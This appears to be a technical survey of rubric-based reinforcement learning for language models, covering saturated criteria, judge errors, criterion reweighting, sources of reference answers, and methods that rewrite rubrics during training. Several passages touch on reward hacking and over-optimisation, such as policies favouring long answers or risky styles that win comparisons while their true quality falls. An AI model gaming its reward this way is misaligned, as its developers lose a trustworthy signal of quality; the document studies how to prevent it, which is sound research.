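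The judge may also miss differences that the criteria cover. RACE uses a judge with 1.7 billion parameters. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better answer, RACE's rubrics averaged 35.0 with that judge and 62.2 with GPT-5.4. On RewardBench 2, a similar test, the averages were 49.2 and 65.7. The small judge evidently missed many distinctions that the rubrics could have supported, so replacing the rubrics would have discarded useful criteria.

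Judges can also make the opposite mistake and give different scores to responses that are equally good on a criterion. If a judge wrongly fails a good response 5% of the time, a criterion that the policy has fully mastered will seem to separate responses in 56% of groups of sixteen. If every other criterion is saturated, the update depends entirely on those errors. A 5% error rate is realistic, since the judges in Tyagi and colleagues' experiments agreed with a more careful reference judge on 91–94% of verdicts.

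A developer can separate these causes by regrading a sample of tied groups. If a stronger judge finds differences with the same rubric, the original judge caused the ties. If it doesn't, the developer can compare the responses without the rubric. Consistent preferences suggest that the rubric lacks a criterion, while no preference suggests that the responses are alike or equally good.

Replacing a criterion that no response meets may be a mistake. *RuACT* added each of 100 such criteria to the prompt, and the share of responses that met them rose from 1.13% to 91.25%. The model could meet the criteria but rarely did so unprompted.

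*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts every criterion during training by comparing two groups of responses. The policy writes one group from the prompt alone and the other from the prompt and the rubric.

| State | Responses that meet it without the rubric | Responses that meet it with the rubric | Change to the criterion |
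|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | All | All | Make it stricter |
| Learnable | None | Some or all | None; train the policy toward the behaviour |
| Too hard | None | None | Relax it to accept partial progress |
| Discriminative | Some | Any number | None |
| Regressive | All | Not all | None |

Only two of the five states lead to a rewrite, and the rewritten criterion keeps its weight and purpose. The method requires a second group of responses for every prompt.

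### How RACE decides when to update the rubric

RACE makes two decisions, one about each rollout group and one about the whole run. For each group of eight responses, it works through these steps:

1. It computes the reward spread and the tie rate. If the spread is above 0.03 and the tie rate is below 0.70, the group is *informative*, and the policy learns from it.
2. Otherwise, it measures how varied the responses are. One measure is the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the total number, and the other is the average distance between numerical representations of the responses' meaning.
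3. If both measures are low, the group is *diversity-collapsed*, and RACE leaves it out of the policy update.
4. If at least one is high enough, the group is *rubric-failed*. RACE leaves it out of the update too, but stores the prompt with its highest- and lowest-scoring responses so that it can later train the rubric generator to separate them.

The limits on spread and ties are starting values. RACE adjusts them during training to hold back about a fifth of groups.

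These rules distinguish uniform responses from varied ones. But when varied responses get tied scores, the rules can't show whether the responses all truly satisfy the rubric or the judge missed differences between them. RACE attributes the ties to the rubric in both cases.

The test for uniform responses may also be too lenient. The listed limit for the three-word measure is 0.05, but eight identical responses with no internal repetition would have a ratio of 1/8, or 0.125. Taken literally, the rule would classify these copies as varied and send them to the rubric generator, which can't separate identical texts.

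Leaving groups out seems to help. RACE's average over eight benchmarks fell from 73.0 to 70.8 when the policy learned from every group. Exactly tied groups have zero advantages, so the drop probably came from near-ties, whose small differences GRPO scales up to the same size as large ones.

The decision about the whole run depends on how common saturation is. At each policy step, RACE finds the fraction $f_t$ of its 64 groups that have both a spread of at most 0.06 and a high average reward. The second condition excludes groups where every response fails, since a harder rubric would only make those worse. RACE then smooths the fraction so that one unusual batch doesn't cause a switch:

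$$\hat f_t=\alpha f_t+(1-\alpha)\hat f_{t-1}$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the newest batch. When $\hat f_t$ reaches 0.40, RACE switches from training the policy to training the rubric generator. It switches back once the generator's average reward over the last five steps is no more than 0.005 above its average over the previous five.

The trigger is partly a schedule. RACE moves the 0.40 limit up or down to keep policy phases near 25 steps, and it adjusts the other limit to keep rubric phases near 12. If the policy trains for too long without a switch, later switches become easier whether or not more groups are saturated. The targets affect the results. With targets of 10 and 5 steps, the benchmark average was 71.4, about as low as the 71.3 from a fixed schedule with the same routing and no trigger.

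*AMARIS* (2026) uses a written report on each batch instead of numerical limits. When the report describes saturation or a plateau, the model that maintains the rubric makes it harder. According to its instructions, drastic changes can destabilise a policy that is learning well.

### Reweighting before replacing

A cheaper option is to keep every criterion and shift weight toward those that still have room for improvement. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, estimate how saturated each criterion is from its scores in the current group, counting the best responses more heavily. They then adjust its weight:

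$$w'_k\propto w_k\,(1-P_k+\epsilon)^{2}$$

$P_k$ is the estimated saturation of criterion $k$, from 0 to 1, $w_k$ is its original weight, and $\epsilon$ is again a small constant. If two criteria start with equal weights and are 90% and 40% saturated, the second gets about 36 times the weight of the first.

Across three models, this raised average benchmark scores by 1.38 to 2.50 points over the best fixed weighting. For one of the models, the pass rate on criteria that were initially hard rose from 39.2% to 47.4%, while the rate on easy criteria hardly changed. The calculation added 36 milliseconds to training steps that took minutes.

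Tyagi and colleagues' method, POW3R, instead gives more weight to criteria that some current responses meet and others don't. It bases each adjustment on the standard deviation of the verdicts, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is now the share of responses that meet the criterion. Weight therefore moves away from criteria that all or none of the responses meet. Focal Reward gives the most weight to the lowest-scoring criteria. That weight could be wasted if every response failed them equally, but exact ties are less likely with its judge's 0–10 scores than with yes-or-no verdicts.

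POW3R also limits how far it can depart from the human weights, multiplying each by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5. Within a category, an optional criterion weighted 0.3 can rise only to 0.45 and an essential one weighted 1.0 can fall only to 0.67, so the essential one always counts for more. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes another method, DIVA, that drops the human weights and uses the variance alone. Under DIVA, an optional criterion that half the responses meet would outweigh an essential one that 95% meet by about five to one.

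On test prompts, POW3R scored 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than the best fixed weighting, and it reached the same validation scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The test kept the original scoring rules, so scores from before and after training are comparable. The adjustments depend on the judge, and Tyagi and colleagues warn that any consistent bias in its verdicts will carry over into the weights. *MetaRubric* (2026) bases its adjustments on a separate grading pass that is not used in the training reward.

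Reweighting can't fix a rubric whose criteria are all saturated, because they cancel at any weight. It changes the balance among criteria that still vary, so it needs at least two that divide the responses differently. Suppose one response meets only the first of two such criteria, and the other three meet only the second. Equal weights give all four the same score, and doubling either weight separates the first response from the rest. If only one criterion still varies, its weight cancels, as in the example of the friendly closing line.

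*RuACT* compared the two remedies, using its own version of POW3R. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO averaged 56.52 on four benchmarks, reweighting 57.28, and splitting saturated criteria into finer ones 57.34. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 45.04, 45.27 and 46.98. New criteria were clearly better than reweighting for the smaller model, but barely better for the larger one. Reweighting is therefore a sensible first step as long as several criteria still separate the responses. New criteria often fail to separate them. Of the 93,523 candidates that *RuACT* tested, 64.10% gave all eight responses the same verdict.

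## Choosing which outputs the new anchors are made from

Raising a standard requires examples of work that exceeds the old one. Examination boards look for these among recent scripts. Real answers also help a model write rubric criteria, since a prompt alone provides little information about what separates an excellent answer from a good one. Developers can draw examples from five sources, some of which become less useful once no other model is better than the policy.

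| Source | What it can reveal | Main cost | Once the policy leads the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own best outputs | Qualities that some of its outputs have and others lack | Many samples, and a judge able to rank them | Still available |
| An earlier checkpoint | How far the policy has moved, and any skill it has lost | Very little | Still available, but often too weak to separate the best outputs |
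| A stronger model | Qualities the policy rarely shows | Generating its answers | Gone, except on tasks where another model is still ahead |
| Outside documents | Facts and requirements missing from every model's output | Finding the documents and turning them into criteria | Still available where documents cover the task |
| Experts who edit outputs | Errors that models share | Hours of skilled work | Still available, but the edits may no longer improve the output |

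### Mistakes about the best outputs cost the most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why an anchor needs to be accurate about the very best responses. It starts from a known result about training with a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The optimal policy gives each response its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ therefore means stronger optimisation.

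Now rank the original policy's responses by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and suppose the anchor gets part of the order wrong. The average true rank of the trained policy's responses is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $u$ is the rank that the anchor gives a response and $q(u)$ is its true rank. This average is also the chance that a response from the trained policy beats one from the original policy. The weight $e^{u/\beta}$ grows exponentially with rank. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the tenth of responses that the anchor ranks highest make up 63% of the trained policy's output, and the bottom half make up less than 1%.

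The next table applies the formula to an anchor that puts half of the responses in reverse order.

| $\beta$ | All in the correct order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Reversing the ranking of the worst half of responses does almost no harm once the policy optimises hard, because the policy has stopped producing them. If the best half is reversed instead, the policy improves at first and then loses nearly all of its gain, although its reward keeps rising. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an anchor ranking only the top 10% of responses correctly soon gets close to the ideal result, and that one ranking the top 40% correctly stays close throughout.

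The theory has some gaps. It assumes there are no ties, but saturated rubrics produce many. It also assumes that the anchor's score depends only on true quality, which rules out a bonus for length, for example. Finally, it concerns the original policy's own best responses, and experiments would have to test whether answers from another model help to rank them.

### Refining rubrics with a stronger model's answers

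A policy rarely produces its best responses, so Zhang and colleagues took examples from stronger models instead. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone and then refined it in rounds:

1. A judge scores all the candidate answers with the current rubric and picks the top two.
2. GPT-4.1 compares these two answers and looks for features that distinguish them.
3. It adds or rewrites criteria so that the rubric captures those features.

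Because each round uses the new rubric to pick the next pair, the comparisons concentrate on the strongest candidates.

In one example, the prompt describes a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye who now has chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed an infected clot in a vein behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then added a requirement for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and made a few other changes to the rubric. With the revised rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

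The refinement broke the tie, but it also determined which differences counted. As printed in the paper, only the lower-scoring answer explains how the infection could have spread from the eye, and neither rubric gives credit for that explanation.

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, with GRPO on 5,000 prompts in each area except finance, which had 1,147. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" pool from 16 leading models. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a finished model built on the same base. HealthBench and PRBench, a similar test for professional work, use expert-written rubrics.

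| Rubric refined with | General win rate | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate | PRBench finance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompt only) | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| 1 good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| 1 great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

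One great pair beat one good pair on every measure, which is fairly direct evidence that example quality matters. The evidence for diversity is weaker. Diversity added 3.0 points to the health win rate but only 1.0 to the general one, and with 1,000 test prompts the sampling error on each figure is about 1.5 points. The diverse pool also included models that may have beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro on some prompts, so better answers could explain part of the gain.

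GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this to test how well each rubric captured one fixed judge's preferences, so the win rates don't measure whether those preferences were right. The two expert-written tests are better evidence of that, and scores on them rose too, though the single good pair lowered the HealthBench score while raising the health win rate.

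To check the explanation, the researchers measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better. On pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% with the original rubric to 49.2% with four great pairs. On pairs from the weaker base model, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. They counted ties as wrong, so 50% isn't the level expected from guessing. The rubric made with diverse pairs gave the best training results even though its agreement on the stronger responses was slightly lower, at 47.9%, so accuracy on these pairs evidently doesn't fully explain the training results.

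Refinement with diverse pairs also delayed the damage from over-optimisation. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained with the original rubric or a single pair peaked early and then declined sharply, while those trained with diverse pairs declined only late in training.

Strong answers are much less useful for training a reward model. In the health experiments, a reward model trained on pairs from the base policy gave a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304. When the pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, these fell to 22.4% and 0.280. Combining both sets of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but left HealthBench at 0.303. A reward model can learn surface features that distinguish Gemini's answers, whereas a written criterion can leave them out. Zhang and colleagues note that other teams have successfully trained reward models on other models' answers, but with up to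 20 million examples.

### When the stronger model runs out

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used strong answers in a similar way for about 110,000 questions. For each question, a model read two high-scoring answers and wrote extra criteria to distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones. With these criteria, a 14-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored 66.2 instead of 65.0 on HealthBench, and 79.5 instead of 75.6 on another medical test.

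Whether there is a stronger model to learn from depends on the task, and can also depend on the prompt. After extra fine-tuning on answers from GPT-5.1, the model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had helped write the rubrics, scored 49.3. By that measure Gemini was no longer a stronger model to learn from, though HealthBench may favour models trained with rubrics. On graduate-level science questions, however, Gemini scored 90.8 and a version of the model trained for science scored 58.5. Even on a single task, a model that is weaker on average may still give the better answer to a particular question.

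A developer can draw as many samples from the policy as needed, but finding exceptional ones takes many samples. The best of 16 random samples falls, on average, at about the 94th percentile of the policy's output. To expect two responses from the top 1%, a developer needs 200 samples per prompt, or a million for a set of 5,000 prompts. Somebody then has to identify the best two, which a saturated rubric can't do.

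A judge ranks outputs somewhat more accurately when it compares them directly. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested two Gemini models on descriptions of simulated moon landings. The models identified the better landing in about 65% of direct comparisons, but got the order right about 56% of the time when they scored each landing separately. When two landings were nearly equal in quality, both methods were close to guessing. Contrasting two of the policy's best outputs could therefore produce criteria based on differences that don't matter.

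A developer can also give the policy more time to think, or ask it to rewrite its answers. Zhang and colleagues mention both as ways to get strong examples, though their experiments used only answers from other models. Or the developer can compare the policy with a different version of itself, as *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* does with its control policy.

Documents can reveal errors that every model makes. If a clinical guideline specifies how long to wait before clamping a premature baby's umbilical cord, it can supply a criterion even if no model knows the answer. Li and colleagues describe earlier work that extracts criteria from academic surveys and web pages, and Shao and colleagues use search results to write their criteria. But a guideline usually lists what an answer must contain, and two answers that contain all of it can still differ in quality. For a film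 script, there may be no such document.

### Comparing the policy with answers from an earlier one

The policy's earlier outputs take little compute to obtain and stay the same throughout training. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this stability makes a fixed earlier policy a better source of reference answers than the current one. They use a reward model that picks the better of two responses and turn its choices into rewards in two ways.

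- *Self-competitive ranking* compares the policy's eight responses to a prompt with one another. The reward for each response is 0.1 times the number of others it beats.
- *Anchor-guided ranking* compares each response with eight answers prepared in advance by a fixed model, called the reference policy. The reward is 0.1 times the number of prepared answers it beats.

Wang and colleagues argue that if the prepared answers came from the current policy, they would improve whenever the policy did. The same response might beat six of them at one point and only three later. They say the policy would then be training against a changing standard, which would make training less stable. Their proof splits the gradient of the expected reward into two parts, one from producing better responses and one from changes in the prepared answers. Keeping the answers fixed removes the second part.

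The proof is a weaker objection to using current-policy answers than it seems. GRPO treats rewards as fixed numbers, so its updates leave out the second part. (If included, that part would exactly cancel the first, since responses from the same policy beat each other half the time on average, however good the policy is.) Yu proves that comparing a policy's samples with one another moves it, on average, toward a higher win rate against a frozen copy of its current version. Each update therefore has a sensible direction, even though the target changes after each one.

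Better reference answers can lower every reward in a group equally without causing a problem, since GRPO ignores the overall level. With fixed reference answers, however, the rewards become more alike as the policy improves beyond them. An earlier checkpoint is therefore probably a good source of reference answers for short runs and for measuring progress, but a poor one for a policy that is already much better than it.

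The experiments don't settle the question, since no run drew the eight prepared answers from the current policy. The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tests of chat quality. The baseline compares each response with a single answer from the current policy and uses the probability output by the reward model as the reward. It differs from the ranking methods in too many ways to isolate the effect of the answers' source.

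| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability baseline | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 10.5 hours |
| Self-competitive | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 13.2 hours |
| Anchor-guided | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 10.6 hours |
| Self-competitive, 8 votes per comparison | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 15.2 hours |
| Anchor-guided, 8 votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 11.8 hours |

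Both ranking methods beat the baseline on all three tests. Comparing the two methods with each other comes closest to testing the argument, because self-competitive ranking uses only current outputs. Across two policies, several training setups and five tests, anchor-guided ranking without extra votes beat self-competitive ranking in 25 of 30 comparisons, usually by a small margin.

However, anchor-guided ranking also used more judgments, which could account for some of its lead. Comparing eight responses with eight prepared answers takes 64 comparisons, while comparing eight responses with one another takes 28. Wang and colleagues present the anchor-guided method as more efficient, but by their formula it needs fewer comparisons for a group of eight only with three or fewer prepared answers. Results improved with more prepared answers up to a point, but levelled off or fell slightly with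 256, perhaps because many of the answers were alike.

### Winning more often can lower the average

Rewards based on wins have another weakness, which remains wherever the opposing answers come from. Yu shows it with a choice between two actions.

| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 every time | 0 |
| B | 1 with 90% probability, −20 with 10% probability | −1.1 |

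B beats A nine times out of ten. Its win rate minus its loss rate is 0.8, so training on comparisons moves the policy toward B. But comparisons don't record how much an output won or lost by. B's reward is 1 when it wins and −20 when it loses, so its average reward is $0.9\times 1-0.1\times 20=-1.1$, and the policy gets worse on average as it wins more often.

Giving GRPO the actual rewards doesn't solve the problem. In Yu's experiments, it still chose B in all 20 runs, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which a large loss inflates. Suppose a group has two As and two Bs. If neither B fails, which happens 81% of the time, each B gets an advantage of +1. If one fails, the rewards 0, 0, 1 and −20 become advantages of +0.54, +0.54, +0.65 and −1.73. The division shrinks the loss from 20 times the usual gain to less than twice the usual gain. Averaged over all cases, the two Bs together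 get an advantage of about +1.4, so the policy learns to choose B. Without the division, they would get −1.1 and the policy would learn to choose A.

The same problem arises when a developer replaces a reference answer with whatever usually beats it. Suppose A is a cautious style of medical answer, and B is a style that most readers find slightly more helpful but that occasionally leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. B would win most comparisons and become the new reference answer. Taking the old reference answer from an earlier checkpoint wouldn't prevent this, because B beats a fixed A just as often.

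The problem disappears when each action always earns the same reward. Yu proves that the best action is then stable under training on comparisons. When outcomes vary, Yu warns that comparisons alone give too little weight to rare, large losses. A developer who cares about such losses has to record how severe they are and check them separately before promoting a new anchor.

### Whether experts can still improve the output

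Experts seem the natural source of new anchors once the policy has passed every other model, but their time is expensive. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), nurse practitioners took 22.5 hours to judge whether 75 single edits to hospital summaries were reasonable, or 18 minutes each. At that rate, one judgment for each of 5,000 prompts would take 1,500 hours, and writing a good edit probably takes longer than checking one.

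Experts may also change very little. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors could edit a model's answers to patients' questions. They edited 34 of 144, and deleted material far more often than they added any. Deletions are useful evidence, because a rubric that lists things to include can easily reward an answer for being too long. But an unedited answer may still have flaws that the doctor overlooked or thought too minor to fix.

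Seeing the model's answer can also influence an expert's judgment. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians made 736 decisions before and after reading a model's answer and its sources. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong decisions, but changed 23 of 521 right ones to wrong. Experts who edit outputs will probably make better exemplars than they could write alone, but also carry over some of the model's mistakes. A developer can reduce this risk by asking experts to write down their own view before they see the output.

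Experts may eventually be unable to improve the model's outputs. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians developed HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. In a related 2025 experiment, physicians reportedly improved answers from earlier models but not those from newer ones. That result still needs confirming, but if it holds, an expert's edit no longer guarantees a better answer, and a developer who labels the edited answer as the new top exemplar may only be paying for a different version of what the policy already writes.

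Experts could still help make anchors in that situation. A physician who can't write a better answer may still be able to choose between two answers, spot a wrong dose or say which omission matters most. Experts' edits may fix serious errors in a few answers even if they bring no improvement on average, so it makes sense to send experts the prompts on which judges disagree. Examination boards already use experts in much this way, and don't require panel members to write better essays than the best pupil.

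## Rewriting rubrics from the policy's current outputs

A model can compare good outputs and turn the differences between them into new criteria. The developer then has to decide what to do with the old criteria. OnlineRubrics, the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, adds new criteria to a fixed human rubric. RLER, which Shao and colleagues developed to train DR Tulu, keeps a permanent rubric alongside a changing pool of extra criteria. RARE, from Tian and colleagues, replaces saturated criteria with new ones and keeps the rest.

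Each team reports that its own method beats a static rubric. Other teams have tried OnlineRubrics and RLER with much less consistent success.

### Adding criteria to a human rubric

At every training step, OnlineRubrics does the following for each prompt:

1. The current policy writes a set of responses, and a *control policy* writes another set. The control is either the model from before training or the policy from the previous step.
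2. A separate model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of responses, one from each set. It looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with positive weights.
3. A further pass merges new criteria that overlap and combines their weights. About eight usually remain.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the current policy's responses on the human criteria and the new ones together, and GRPO updates the policy.

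As printed, the algorithm starts each step with an empty list of new criteria, so nothing carries over to the next time the policy responds to the prompt.

The researchers instruct o3-mini to watch for reward hacking and to base every criterion on one of the two responses, not on its own knowledge. Basing criteria on the responses stops the model from inventing requirements unrelated to them. It also makes the rubric unlikely to include a requirement that both responses miss.

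In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for an economical way to make a compound from glyoxal. The human rubric's positive criteria are worth 51 points. OnlineRubrics added 13 criteria worth another 43, nearly half of the new total. One of them repeats the human rubric's requirement that the plan start from glyoxal, so that requirement's weight effectively rose from 5 to 9. The merging pass compares new criteria only with one another, so it can't catch one that duplicates a human criterion.

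### How far an incomplete rubric can mislead training

The case for adding criteria rests on a bound. The researchers assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria and that the rubric contains some of these, with the right weights. Let $g_U$ be the gradient, meaning the direction and size of the policy's update, under the true reward, and let $g_R$ be the gradient under the rubric. Then

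$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\times\sum_{k\ \text{missing}}|w_k|$$

The square root measures how sensitive the response probabilities are to the policy's parameters $\theta$, and it doesn't depend on the rubric. The sum is the total absolute weight of the missing criteria. If that total is 20, adding a missing criterion with weight 5 to the rubric lowers the bound by a quarter.

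The proof starts from the difference between the two rewards, which is the number of points a response earns on the missing criteria. If all responses earn the same number, the difference shifts every reward equally and the gradient doesn't change. The error therefore depends on how much those points vary, and their standard deviation can't exceed the total missing weight. (It can't exceed half of that weight, in fact, so the bound is at least twice as large as it needs to be.)

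Leaving a criterion out of the rubric does harm only when some of the policy's current outputs meet it and others don't, which is a good reason to look for new criteria in those outputs.

But a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Suppose a rubric lacks two equally important criteria, one for covering every option and one for being brief, and each response meets exactly one of them. All responses would earn the same total on the missing criteria, so the gradient is correct without them. Adding only the coverage criterion halves the bound but makes the gradient wrong, because the rubric now rewards coverage but not brevity.

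The most important assumption is that the added criteria are true. A false criterion increases the possible error by its own weight, and the researchers' own example shows how easily one could be added. They imagine a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that mentions limewater turning milky. As an example of a desirable quality the rubric overlooks, they give the statement that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that statement would reward a mistake.

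*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how common bad criteria are. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write its own criteria, and three annotators with experience of medical rubrics checked the criteria for 20 prompts. They found that 39% were invalid without screening (75 of 192), compared with 5% when a frozen copy of the original model screened them first (8 of 157).

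Suppose a developer adds ten criteria of weight 1. If 39% are false and the others were missing, the bound falls by 6.1 and rises by 3.9, for a net reduction of 2.2. With 5% false, the net reduction is 9.0. If more than half are false, the bound rises. The annotators also counted duplicates as invalid, and these cause errors too, because they give one requirement too much weight.

The bound also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can magnify a small error when the rewards in a group are nearly equal.

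### What OnlineRubrics gained

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, in separate runs, on 1,864 expert-written science and mathematics problems. Every prompt had a human-written rubric, with about 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for expert ones. The next table shows results for the general prompts. The held-out prompts have human rubrics with no added criteria. The other columns show win rates on public tests of chat quality.

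| Training reward | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubric plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, control from before training | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, control from previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

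The headline gain of "up to 8%" is a percentage-point gain, from an AlpacaEval win rate of 46.4% to 55.0%. Adjusting for length reduces it to 2.4 points, and the other version of the method gains 3.5 points after the same adjustment. The human rubric alone raised the unadjusted win rate by 16.4 points but did not raise the adjusted rate. AlpacaEval's judge evidently prefers long answers, and all of these training methods seem to produce them.

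Scores rose by about 2 points on held-out prompts and from 39.2 to 41.5 on the expert problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, they rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, a gain small enough to be noise.

In the row for single responses, o3-mini wrote criteria after reading one response from the original model, so the criteria didn't follow the policy's progress. They still produced 1.9 of the 2.2 points gained on held-out prompts, so much of that gain may come from having a longer rubric, whether or not it keeps up with the policy. Criteria from pairs did clearly better on the chat tests. No run used criteria that were written once from pairs and then frozen, so it is unclear how much of the remaining advantage came from comparing responses and how much from repeating the comparison during training.

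Control responses from the original model and from the previous step's policy gave similar results, even though the original model falls further behind as training goes on and the previous step's policy is almost the same as the current one. Two samples from nearly the same policy seem to differ enough to suggest useful criteria.

### Keeping a permanent rubric beside a changing one

DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a long report with citations. No fixed rubric can anticipate every fact that such a search might turn up. RLER, short for Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics, handles this with two sets of criteria:

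1. Before training, the system searches the web for each question and passes the results to GPT-4.1, which writes a permanent rubric.
2. At each training step, the policy searches and writes several reports on the question.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the search results behind them and the existing criteria, then writes new criteria. Positive ones give credit for strengths or newly found facts. Negative ones penalise faults, such as text copied from a source.
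4. GPT-4.1-mini scores the reports, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. The system deletes any criterion in the changing pool on which all reports scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only a fixed number from the top. The permanent rubric is exempt.

GPT-4.1 has more information than the policy had when it wrote any one report, because it has the search results from all of them. If the searches for only one report turned up a relevant clinical trial, the rubric for every report can include a criterion about that trial. Shao and colleagues call this extra information *privileged information*. With it, the rubric can draw on facts beyond what either model remembers.

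To measure the value of the changing pool, Shao and colleagues trained a second model with the permanent rubric alone. Over about 2,500 steps, its average score on three tests fell up to 2 points behind the first model's, and the gap widened as training went on. They attribute the gap to new knowledge that the policy finds and the pool then captures. Saturation of the permanent rubric would have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

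Two points is small compared with the gain from the whole reinforcement learning stage, which raised DR Tulu's average on four tests from 53.9 to 65.6. The quality of the permanent rubric also mattered. In shorter runs with static rubrics only, the average after 500 steps was 56.7 with criteria based on search results and 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory. One general prompt for all questions gave 54.8, almost the same as the starting model's 54.7.

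RLER doesn't seem to need a stronger model to write and apply the criteria. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built DR Tulu from. After 1,000 steps the average had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. But that run also included initial rubrics and, for a while, a separate reward for citations, so it doesn't show that the criteria Qwen3-8B wrote during training helped.

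### Replacing only the saturated criteria

OnlineRubrics and RLER both keep a rubric's original criteria and add new ones. Tian and colleagues were concerned that adding and reselecting criteria could displace ones that still separate good outputs from bad. RARE, which they published in October 2026, revises only criteria that no longer do.

They tested it on scripts for short videos. For each request, the policy writes eight scripts, and Qwen3.7-Plus scores them on a rubric of three to eight criteria. RARE then takes these steps:

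1. It finds the saturated criteria. A criterion on which all eight scripts scored badly stays, because the policy may still learn to meet it.
2. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and writes replacements for up to three saturated criteria. Each replacement targets a difference in quality that the remaining criteria miss, and keeps the maximum score of the criterion it replaces.
3. The judge scores the same eight scripts on the replacements.
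4. RARE combines these scores with the existing scores on all the other criteria, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. RARE saves the revised rubric for the policy's next visit to the same request.

If $m_j$ is the maximum for criterion $j$, the reward for script $i$ after a revision is

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{replaced}}s'_{ij}+\sum_{j\ \text{kept}}s_{ij}}{\sum_j m_j}$$

where $s'_{ij}$ is the script's score on a replacement and $s_{ij}$ its score on a criterion that stayed.

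In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story included everything the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script kept full marks because its final reveal explained the clues. Another got zero because it presented the ghost as a fear of failure but left the supernatural events unexplained.

Tian and colleagues also tested a version with one shared rubric for each type of video. GPT-5.4 revised each rubric five times during a training run after reading 12 to 16 scripts written for different requests. The next table gives average scores on 596 new requests across four training runs. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored 63.66.

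| Training rubric | Separate rubric for each request | Shared rubric for each video type |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 71.98 | 72.81 |
| RARE, replacements penalise flaws | 75.80 | |
| RARE, replacements of both kinds | 74.63 | |
| RARE, replacements reward virtues | 73.96 | |
| RARE, shared rubric | | 73.89 |
| RLER, adapted by Tian and colleagues | 70.37 | |
| MPO, adapted by Tian and colleagues | | 71.61 |

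The best version beat its static counterpart by 3.82 points, and by at least 3.55 on each of the three types of video. It needed only 7.8% more calls to the judge and rubric-writing models.

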